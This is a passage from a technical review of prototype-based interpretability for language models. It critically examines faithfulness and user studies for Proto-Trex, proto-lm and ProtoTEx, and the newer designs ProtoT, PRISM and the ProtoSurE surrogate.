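Several of the text papers test faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that a model's decision process can't be observed directly, so every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and it treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. One way to judge a proxy is to check whether its results differ between the sentiment encoder and the length encoder.

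For each test review, Friedrich and colleagues removed the top prototype in the explanation and measured accuracy again. These are their results on film reviews, in percent:

| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84.57 | 49.91 |
| GPT-2, after user edits to the prototypes | 84.80 | 55.74 |
| Sentence-BERT | 80.05 | 69.66 |
| Sentence-BERT, after user edits | 80.24 | 70.76 |

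With two classes, an accuracy of 49.91% is no better than guessing. At least four in ten of the GPT-2 model's correct predictions must have changed, compared with about one in eight for Sentence-BERT. Friedrich and colleagues take the drops as confirming that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification.

The top prototype clearly matters to the head, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees this, because removing the largest supporting term from a sum makes the predicted class less likely to win. How far accuracy falls depends on how much of the score came from that term, so the test measures how concentrated the decision is. A head that divided its decision evenly among several prototypes would lose less accuracy, and its explanation would be just as exact. The GPT-2 result also suggests that the weak penalty on the last layer's weights did little to stop the network from relying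 on one prototype. Friedrich and colleagues don't report the effect of removing a random prototype, which would have been a useful comparison.

Xie and colleagues removed larger groups of prototypes. For each input, they zeroed the last-layer weights of the 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of prototypes most similar to it. They call the relative drop in the predicted class's score comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the relative drop when they keep only those prototypes, so a lower value is better. Averaged over four tasks, comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the top prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more. Removing the least similar prototypes had relatively little effect.

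This result shows that the most similar prototypes also tend to contribute most to the score. That matters because proto-lm's explanations display the most similar prototypes, which don't always contribute most. In the Yelp example, the largest contribution came from a prototype with a fairly low similarity. The percentages are less meaningful because they can change when the model's probabilities don't. In the earlier two-dimensional example with reciprocal distances and proto-lm's starting weights, removing the nearest prototype lowers the positive score by 86%. Adding 0.5 to every weight reduces that drop to 67% without changing any probability.

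Neither removal test would distinguish the sentiment encoder from the length encoder. The two encoders produce the same vectors for the reviews where length and sentiment agree, so removing a prototype has the same effect on both models. The tests provide evidence about the head, which was already transparent.

### Removing words

Another test by Friedrich and colleagues does involve the encoder. They deleted the words that people had marked as justifying each film review's label, then ran the whole model again. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.22 with Sentence-BERT and 0.12 with GPT-2. When they kept only the marked words, it rose by 0.08 with Sentence-BERT and fell by 0.02 with GPT-2. They conclude that the models are generally faithful classifiers because the words people marked agree with the models' internal reasons.

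The scores suggest that both models use the marked words, and that those words are nearly enough for the prediction. But the test doesn't require prototypes and would also work on the base model, for which Friedrich and colleagues report no score. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether adding prototypes made the model rely more on sensible words.

The test also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgements or labels to evaluate faithfulness. A model that relied on the wrong words would do badly on this test even if its explanation accurately showed that it did. In the original version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, researchers remove or keep the words that the explanation ranks highest, but Proto-Trex's sentence-level explanations don't rank the input's words.

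Deleting words also shortens a text, so deleting "cold" and "rude" from the 12-word complaint changes both encoders' outputs, the sentiment encoder's from −2 to 0 and the length encoder's from −2 to −1. Deleting two other words instead would separate the two effects, because the sentiment encoder's output would stay at −2 while the length encoder's would again move to −1.

### Asking people to predict the model

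Das and colleagues ran two studies with people who were not experts on propaganda. They chose 20 test sentences so that the model was right on half, and told participants that the model was wrong half the time. Each explanation consisted of five training sentences.

Das and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a sentence contained propaganda. Participants were right 59% of the time without help and 44% of the time when they also saw five random training sentences. The researchers then selected subsets of the answers to simulate models of different accuracy. When the model was always right, participants who saw its predictions and explanations were right 84% of the time. When it was always wrong, their accuracy fell to 26%, or 38% if they saw only the explanations. When it was right half the time, participants did better than with random sentences but worse than without help.

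Showing the examples and predictions together makes people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. As Das and colleagues point out, this is useful when the model is accurate enough, but it doesn't make the examples faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Its users would perform better because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model decides.

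The other study measured simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output. Participants predicted it correctly in 50% of cases with prototype examples and 43.3% with random ones. Das and colleagues put random guessing at 40%, because one of the five answer options was "I have no idea". Participants chose that option 8% of the time with prototype examples and 23.3% with random ones. Of the remaining answers, 54% were correct with prototype examples and 56% with random ones. The prototypes seem to have made people more willing to guess but no more accurate when they did.

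The percentages are consistent with 60 answers per condition. If so, the difference between 50% and 43.3% is four answers. Participants correctly predicted the model's output in 57% of the cases where it was right and 43% of those where it was wrong. People who ignored the examples and gave their own opinion would produce much the same pattern. If they were right 59% of the time, as in the other study, they would agree with the model in 59% of the cases where it was right and at most 41% of those where it was wrong.

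Xie and colleagues report much higher figures for proto-lm, with three crowd workers judging each example. They compare its prototypes with LIME, which estimates how much each word of an input influenced the prediction, and with two methods based on gradients:

| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
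| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The main experiment used 50 examples from each dataset, which gives 150 answers per method. If the comparison with LIME used the same number, the prototypes' 2.7-point lead on SST-2 amounts to four answers. Some of the percentages fit 300 answers better, which would make the lead eight answers. Chance could easily produce either difference, so the result suggests that prototypes are about as helpful as LIME, but not that they are better.

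The gap between 90% here and 50% for ProtoTEx probably comes more from the tasks and models than from the explanations. Xie and colleagues deliberately used their most accurate models. An SST-2 model that is right about 97% of the time should make only one or two errors in 50 examples, so workers who recognise a favourable film review will usually predict the model's output correctly. In the ProtoTEx study, the model was wrong on half the sentences, and propaganda is hard to recognise.

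The examples can also reveal the model's label. A film-review sentence shown with five favourable phrases was presumably labelled positive, even if the reader does not know why the encoder represents the phrases as similar to it. Likewise, with either restaurant model, anyone who sees "Lovely food, kind staff" will predict a positive label for "Great soup, friendly waiter".

A counterfactual test, in which people predict what the model will do with an edited input, would be more revealing. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods in controlled experiments with text and tabular data. People's predictions clearly improved in only two cases, with LIME on tabular data and with a prototype method in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of an explanation's quality didn't predict whether it helped them.

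A counterfactual test would distinguish between the two encoders. A participant who saw praise given as the reason for a positive label would expect "Cold soup, rude waiter" to get a negative label, which would be correct for the sentiment model and wrong for the length model. The positive result in counterfactual tests is therefore better evidence for prototype explanations than either study of the text designs, although it comes from a different prototype model. Neither the ProtoTEx paper nor the proto-lm paper reports such a test.

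### Contesting decisions and finding bad data

Training examples can help a user even without a full account of the encoder. Someone whose post was wrongly labelled as propaganda can look at the five training sentences shown with it and argue that they are nothing like the post, or that one of them has the wrong label. An ordinary linear head provides no examples for the user to dispute.

The examples can also reveal problems in the training data. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net model for skin lesions in which one prototype responded to coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. A person could find this shortcut by looking at the prototype. They also describe ProtoPDebug, which lets users flag misleading prototypes and adds a term to the loss to stop the model from learning them again.

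In the restaurant example, someone who read all the positive prototypes might notice that every displayed review had four words. This would give them reason to suspect that the encoder relies on length, and lengthening a few reviews would confirm it. Prototypes can therefore suggest what to test, especially when users look at all of them instead of the few behind a single prediction.

Deleting the suspicious prototype wouldn't solve the problem, because the encoder would still arrange the reviews by length and the remaining prototypes would reflect that arrangement. Interactive Proto-Trex has this limitation because users edit the prototypes and then retrain only the last layer. In their ethics statement, Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained model beneath the prototypes may be biased, and argue that prototypes reduce the risk of misinterpretation but can't remove it.

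### Training the encoder with the prototypes

Another reply is that the encoder isn't a fixed black box when it trains together with the prototypes. The prototype losses change where the encoder places each text, so the explanation helps shape the computation it describes. Li and colleagues attribute their image network's performance mainly to its adaptive space.

This differs from a post hoc method, but the usual losses depend only on distances and labels. The length encoder and the sentiment encoder produce the same distances for every training review, so their losses are equal and joint training does not favor either one on that basis. Either might still be simpler for a particular network to learn.

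Joint training would provide better evidence if it included examples that separate the possible cues. PIP-Net pretrains its prototypes on pairs of altered versions of the same image, rewarding similar representations. A text model could do the same with a review and a longer paraphrase. The length encoder would then have a high loss because it would place the two versions far apart. The random compression that Hoffmann and colleagues used similarly makes one suspect cue much less useful, though it doesn't reveal which cues the encoder uses.

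One can also compare the prototypes with labels not used in training, as Das and colleagues did with propaganda techniques. The differences they found between techniques are some of the best evidence that ProtoTEx's encoder preserves meaningful distinctions. These differences don't show that the encoder recognises the techniques themselves, since sentences that use the same technique may also share a topic or a source.

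### Tracing a similarity back to the words

Attribution methods can help explain the encoder's part in a prediction by estimating how much each part of the input contributes to an output. Integrated gradients, for example, moves gradually from an uninformative reference input to the actual input and adds up how the output responds to each feature along the way. The output could be the text's similarity to a prototype rather than a class score.

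Ordinary attribution methods handle one input at a time, but a comparison with a projected prototype involves two texts. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* extends integrated gradients to this case. The method accounts for the encoder's full computation and requires only that the encoder be differentiable. As *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains, the result is a table showing how much each pair of tokens, one from each text, contributes to the similarity.

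In the exact version, the entries add up to the predicted similarity, but the encoder first needs some fine-tuning. An approximate version works on existing encoders without this step, and the survey reports that it correlates sufficiently with the exact one. Where a prototype doesn't correspond to a text, ordinary integrated gradients could still attribute the similarity to the input's words.

This would link the words to the class score, because the head is a weighted sum. In the Yelp example, prototype P4 had a similarity of 0.84 and a weight of 3.04, so it contributed 2.55. Suppose an attribution method assigned 0.50 of the similarity to "good food", 0.30 to "kind service" and 0.04 to the other words. Multiplying by the weight gives contributions of 1.52, 0.91 and 0.12 to the positive score. (The division among the words is invented, but the other numbers are from the paper.)

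Attribution would also distinguish the two encoders. For the sentiment encoder, "great" and "friendly" would account for the similarity, whereas for the length encoder all the words would contribute about equally. The prototypes alone can't provide this evidence about the encoder. The deletion procedure in *This Reads Like That* provides some of the same information more simply.

Combining prototypes with an attribution method makes part of the explanation post hoc again, which the designers of prototype models wanted to avoid. The attribution also depends on the choice of reference input. The combined explanation would be exact for the head but, for the encoder, only as faithful as the attribution method, though it would still explain more than prototypes alone.

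Another option is to change one property of a text at a time and measure how its similarity to each prototype changes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) gives each ProtoPNet prototype an importance score for each of five visual characteristics. One prototype depended more on hue than on shape, which a reader couldn't have learned from the picture alone. For text, the characteristics could be length, topic, sentiment, formality and the names mentioned. These are harder to change independently than the hue of a photograph, because a longer review usually has more content. But even a rough test would show whether a prototype responds to what its displayed texts seem to have in common.

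Such measurements would suit the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg want, in which a method can be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs and not for others. For example, the designer of a review classifier might report that doubling a review's length changes its nearest prototype in 3% of cases, while reversing its sentiment does so in 90%. A user would then know something about the encoder, and whether the figures were worse for long reviews. A more radical approach is to put prototypes inside the network instead of on top of it, so that less of the computation comes before the prototypes.

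## Prototypes built into language models or fitted beside them

A prototype head explains the last step of a model's computation but not the encoder below it. One newer language model has prototypes in every layer, and another trains its whole network together with the prototypes at its output. A different approach leaves a large language model unchanged and trains a small prototype classifier to copy its answers.

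### Prototypes in place of self-attention

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, built a language model called ProtoT, in which prototypes replace self-attention. Each layer has 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls one channel through which earlier tokens can influence later ones. To process a token, a layer works as follows:

1. It compares the vector of every earlier token with the 32 prototypes. A softmax turns the results into shares that add up to one, which determine how much of that token goes into each channel.
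2. Each channel computes a weighted average of the earlier tokens, after a learned transformation. A token's weight is its share multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance, at a rate the channel learns.
3. The layer compares a transformed copy of the current token with the same prototypes. This gives another 32 shares, and the layer mixes the channel averages in those proportions.
4. A feed-forward network, the same kind as in an ordinary transformer, processes the result.

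Suppose a channel has a half-life of five tokens. The previous token put a share of 0.2 into it, and a token six places back put in a share of 0.8. The older token's weight halves over the extra five places, so the two weights are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4, and the older token supplies two thirds of the average.

Each channel divides by its total weight, so it produces a full-strength average even when no earlier token matched its prototype well. If a text never mentions women, a channel that specialises in women still contains an average of the tokens that matched it slightly. Instance normalisation in ProtoTEx has the same drawback because it also keeps only relative closeness.

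ProtoT has no loss term that pulls prototypes towards training texts. Its narrow channels push prototypes to specialise, because a channel that handles several unrelated meanings has to average them together. Yordanov and colleagues find out what a prototype responds to by looking up the sequences that write to it most strongly.

They trained every model from scratch. The largest ProtoT has 12 layers, vectors of 512 numbers and about 40 million parameters, and was trained on a 250-million-token sample of educational web pages. On unseen text it reached a perplexity of 29.5, meaning that its predictions of the next token were as uncertain as a choice among 29.5 equally likely tokens. A transformer with self-attention and otherwise the same design reached 25.8. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, ProtoT averaged 67.6 and the transformer 71.6.

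When a language model compared generated texts in pairs, ProtoT's Elo rating was 46 points above the transformer's, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. ProtoT's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but it became faster than the transformer only at about 32,000 tokens. A small version got worse at much shorter lengths, with perplexity rising from 80.7 to 83.0 when the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, while all three comparison models improved.

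### What the channels reveal

Yordanov and colleagues say that the design could make it possible to interpret the model's reasoning. They find that early layers tend to encode surface patterns and deeper layers more composite and abstract meanings, with exceptions such as a prototype in the first layer that responds to stories about school. These findings help explain how each layer sorts tokens, but not how the result of one layer leads to the next, because the experiments examine prototypes one at a time and don't follow a prediction through a chain of them.

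Their most direct evidence comes from disabling a prototype and measuring how the probability of a related word changes. One prototype in layer 9 responds to words such as "women" and "girls". In one sentence, blocking writes to its channel lowered the probability of "women" from 3.21% to about 2.68%, a relative drop of 16.6%. Across the five sentences tested for that word, the average change was −3.1%, and the probability rose in two of them.

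In this experiment, Yordanov and colleagues describe blocking either the write step or the read step as equivalent to shutting the channel, so both should give the same result. But they report in the same sentence that blocking the read step raised the probability by 7.6%. Perhaps they applied the block before the softmax, which would redistribute the blocked channel's share to other channels instead of silencing it.

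Two more models trained from different random starts each had a matching prototype for "COVID", which is good evidence that the design encourages specialisation. The prototype's effect on predictions is less stable. In one of the new models, blocking writes lowered the probability of "COVID" in nine sentences and raised it in seven, and the largest change was an increase of 27%. The summary table doesn't show this because, where there are several prototypes or models, it uses the most negative change for each sentence. Reinitialising the "New Zealand" prototype had a more consistent effect, lowering the probability of "zealand" in all four test sentences by 1% to 21%.

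To test how much the visible part of the computation matters, Yordanov and colleagues altered sentences slightly, for example with a typo, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They then forced each altered sentence to use the original sentence's shares. This would have undone most of the shift if the edits had changed the predictions by sending tokens to the wrong channels. On average, it removed 19% of the shift for punctuation changes, 11% for typos, 4% for synonyms, and almost none for the other four kinds of edit.

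So most of the effect came from the content the tokens wrote rather than from which channels they wrote to. A reader can see, for example, that "nurse" went mostly into channel 14, but the content it added is a vector of 256 numbers with no agreed meaning. The feed-forward networks, which hold about 80% of the weights in each layer, are as hard to interpret as those in an ordinary transformer.

### A fixed effect on the next word

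In *Prototype Language Models* and its model PRISM, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary transformer, self-attention included, and change only how it produces scores for the next token. PRISM does this in four steps:

1. The transformer turns the text so far into a vector $z$.
2. PRISM computes the cosine similarity between $z$ and every prototype, replaces negative values with zero and keeps the largest few. These are the activations $a_i$.
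3. It multiplies each of these prototypes by its activation and adds them up. The residual $r$ is the difference between $z$ and this sum.
4. The output matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, converts each part into scores:

$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)$$

The term $Wp_i$ is a list of scores, one per vocabulary token, and is the same for every text. Only the factor $a_i$, which scales the whole list, depends on the text.

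Suppose $z = (4, 3)$ and the two prototypes are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The activations are 0.8 and 0.6, so the weighted sum of the prototypes is $(3.2, 2.4)$ and the residual is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the row of $W$ for the word "heat" is $(1, 0.5)$, the prototypes contribute 3.2 and 1.2 to the word's score and the residual contributes 1.1, for a total of 5.5.

An ordinary output layer would compute the same total from $z$ directly. If the first prototype were at $(2, 0)$, it would contribute 1.6, the residual would contribute 2.7, and the total would still be 5.5. The split is exact for any prototypes, even random ones, because the residual includes whatever they miss. Exactness therefore does not show that the prototypes are meaningful, and training has to make them so.

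PRISM's loss adds three terms to cross-entropy. One penalises large residuals. The other two pull each prototype towards its nearest token vector in the batch and each token vector towards its nearest prototype, much like the distance terms in ProtoTEx. Ley and colleagues don't project prototypes onto training examples, because one occurrence of a token in context has only one observed next word, whereas a prototype should represent a range of continuations.

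To measure how much the prediction depends on the prototypes, they trained a 124-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model's loss was 1.25. Removing the prototype terms raised it by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64, which nearly doubles the perplexity. The prediction depends mostly on the prototypes, but an explanation that ignores the residual is incomplete.

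One of their examples is a sentence from a story, which says that things that break "can be fixed with a little". One prototype mostly supports "bit" as the next word, another supports "help" and "work", and a third supports "love" and "care". The reader sees both the training passages near each prototype and the words it promotes, which is more than a prototype head for classification shows.

### The cost of training with prototypes

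Ley and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. The table compares each ordinary model with PRISM after 10 billion tokens of training. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks, which the models did without further training.

| Parameters | Training text | Perplexity, ordinary → PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary → PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 → 23.56 | 44.23 → 42.91 |
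| 350 million | FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 → 20.22 | 46.20 → 44.88 |
| 760 million | FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 → 18.38 | 47.35 → 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 → 15.96 | 48.89 → 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion | Nemotron-CC | 15.50 → 17.90 | 49.67 → 47.32 |

PRISM has the higher perplexity in all five rows, by roughly 5% to 15%. The prototype layer's arithmetic leaves the scores unchanged, so the difference presumably comes from the extra loss terms, which restrict the vectors that the transformer can produce.

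Average accuracy slightly understates the difference because some of the tasks are too hard for any of these models. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, they all score between 50% and 54%. On the easier of two science-question sets, PRISM lost 5.4 points in the Nemotron-CC comparison, and it needed 50 billion tokens of that text to match the ordinary model trained on 10 billion. The only row without a loss of accuracy comes from a later run with 16,384 prototypes, 32 of them active at a time. The smaller models have 8,192 prototypes with up to 256 active, which is too many contributions for anyone to read for every word.

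### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Unlike the text classifiers in the previous sections, PRISM trains its transformer from scratch. Ley and colleagues also added prototypes to an ordinary model already trained on TinyStories. In that case they trained only the new prototypes, the output matrix and, in some versions, a small adapter.

The loss was 1.23 to 1.25, about the same as PRISM's 1.25, but the prototypes were much further from real text. When each prototype was compared with its nearest token vector, where 1 is a perfect match, the best version scored 0.47 and PRISM scored 0.99. This is relevant to any prototype head on a frozen encoder, because good predictions were easy to keep, but getting prototypes that resembled actual examples mostly required training the network along with them.

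Joint training also affects the layers below the output. In PRISM, the similarity of two tokens' vectors two layers before the end already predicts fairly well whether they will share prototypes. But the transformer is still as opaque as any other, so the objection to final-layer explanations applies to PRISM too. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM exposes only the final step of the computation, and suggest putting prototypes inside the layers in future versions.

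It also limits their method for estimating which training passages influenced a prediction. The method estimates how a passage would have changed the prototypes with the rest of the network held fixed, so it leaves out any influence the passage had by changing the transformer. It was about 470 times as fast as an established method that covers the whole network, mainly because PRISM can store a short record for each training token in advance.

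### Removing and amplifying prototypes

Because each prototype has a fixed list of scores, one can subtract those scores while the model generates text. In the example above, removing the first prototype lowers the score of "heat" from 5.5 to 2.3, and doubling the prototype's scores raises it to 8.7.

Ley and colleagues used this to reduce sexual content without retraining. With a keyword filter, they found that 86 of the 16,384 prototypes had lists favouring sexual words, and they suppressed all 86 while generating 50,000 texts. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 2. The average for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while average quality stayed at about 1.0.

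The intervention subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which goes well beyond removing it, so in the example "heat" would end up at −10.5. Since keywords determined which prototypes to suppress, much of the effect may be a penalty on those words. Lowering the scores of the same words directly would show whether the prototypes add anything.

### Copying a large model's answers

ProtoSurE, from Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, explains the classifications of an existing large language model without changing it. It is a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to give the same answers, so that its explanations can stand in for the larger model's. Wei and colleagues applied it to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

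1. They ask the large model to classify 2,000 texts per dataset and keep its answers as training labels, whether or not they are correct.
2. ProtoSurE splits each text into sentences, and a pretrained encoder turns each sentence into token vectors.
3. An attribution method estimates how much each token mattered to the large model. ProtoSurE uses these estimates when it combines the token vectors into one vector per sentence.
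4. It computes the cosine similarity of each sentence to between 10 and 100 prototypes, which start at the centres of clusters of training sentences. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores, and ProtoSurE adds up the scores of all the sentences.

The encoder is probably frozen, given learning rates of 0.002 to 0.02. As with other cosine heads, a surrogate with this linear layer is equivalent to a linear classifier on the sum of the normalised sentence vectors.

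In their illustration, a sentence in a hotel review that matches a cleanliness prototype contributes 0.87 towards "positive", one about service contributes 0.70, and one about breakfast contributes 0.45. The breakfast sentence contains a complaint about a few cold pastries and praise for the coffee. A prototype for breakfast in general can't measure how much of the sentence is a complaint.

ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the large model for 89.6% of texts on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2%, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on encyclopedia entries, to 98.7%, for Mistral on hotel reviews. (Some of the tables are inconsistent. For the small Llama on consumer complaints, agreement is 80.1% in one and 87.4% in another.) The large model is unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, but about one text in ten gets an explanation for an answer the large model didn't give.

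### Why agreement doesn't show a shared reason

Two classifiers can agree simply because both are usually right. If a large model and its imitator each label 97% of hotel reviews correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 94% of the reviews, even if the imitator has learned nothing specific to the large model. Agreement on the texts that the large model gets wrong would be much better evidence that the imitator has learned the large model's behavior, but Wei and colleagues don't report it separately.

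Even if ProtoSurE agreed with the large model on every test example, the two could be using different features. Suppose the large model classified restaurant reviews by length, like the length encoder in the earlier example, and ProtoSurE was trained on its answers for reviews where length and sentiment coincide. ProtoSurE could match every answer by comparing sentiment, and would then explain a label by citing praise that the large model had not used.

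The imitator needs little information about what the large model relied on. When Wei and colleagues removed the token attributions, the imitator's only source of that information, agreement fell by just 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

They also tested the explanations on the large model itself, a more informative test. Removing the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked highest changed the large model's answer in 18.7% of cases, compared with 15.8% for integrated gradients. ProtoSurE had the best average on all six such measures, but the absolute values are low. Its ranking of sentences had a correlation of only 0.105 with how much the large model's confidence fell when each sentence was deleted. For the larger Llama on film reviews, the correlation was slightly negative.

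Ranking sentences by how much the confidence drops when each is deleted would score a perfect 1 on that measure by definition. This takes one extra run of the large model per sentence. ProtoSurE already needs access to the large model for every explanation, because its attributions come from gradients inside that model. Compared with deletion, it adds a link to similar sentences, and this link describes the surrogate.

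### What each design opens, and who names the prototypes

| | ProtoT | PRISM | ProtoSurE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the prototypes are | Every layer | Output of the language model | A separate classifier |
| Network below or beside them | Trained from scratch with them | Trained from scratch with them | Large model already trained and left unchanged |
| Open to inspection | Which earlier tokens reach which channel | Which prototypes raise or lower each word's score | How the imitator scores each sentence |
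| Still closed | Content of the channels, feed-forward networks | The whole transformer, the residual | The large model and the imitator's encoder |
| Who writes the labels | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated |

ProtoT makes part of the computation interpretable at every layer, but its prototypes have the weakest connection to examples. They serve as communication channels, and Ley and colleagues distinguish such channels from case-based prototypes, which training keeps close to real texts. PRISM's prototypes are connected to real texts, but only at the output. ProtoSurE is the only one of the three that works with a model already in use, but it makes none of that model's computation interpretable.

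The prototypes' names add a further layer of interpretation. In PRISM, Claude Sonnet 4 names each prototype based on the words it promotes and a summary of nearby passages. One prototype, named "psychological concepts", lies near passages that end in "a sense of" and promotes words including "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". The name "nouns that follow 'a sense of'" would fit just as well but lead a reader to expect something different. The names play no part in predictions, and Ley and colleagues describe them as an offline convenience.

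GPT-5.1 reads the ten sequences that most activate each ProtoT prototype, names their theme, and scores from 1 to 10 how clearly one theme stands out. ProtoT's prototypes averaged 6.52. For comparison, Yordanov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's vectors into many rarely active parts, on the comparison transformer. They selected the autoencoder features that varied most or fired most often, and these averaged 5.91. They consider this selection favorable to the autoencoder, but features that fire often may also be the least specific. Despite ProtoT's higher score, GPT-5.1 counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per ProtoT prototype.

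In a control test on sets of ten random sentences, GPT-5.1 still judged that an average of 4.03 sentences per set contained the main theme. A fluent label is therefore weak evidence that a prototype has a single meaning. A stricter test would give someone only the label and ask them to predict which new texts will activate the prototype.
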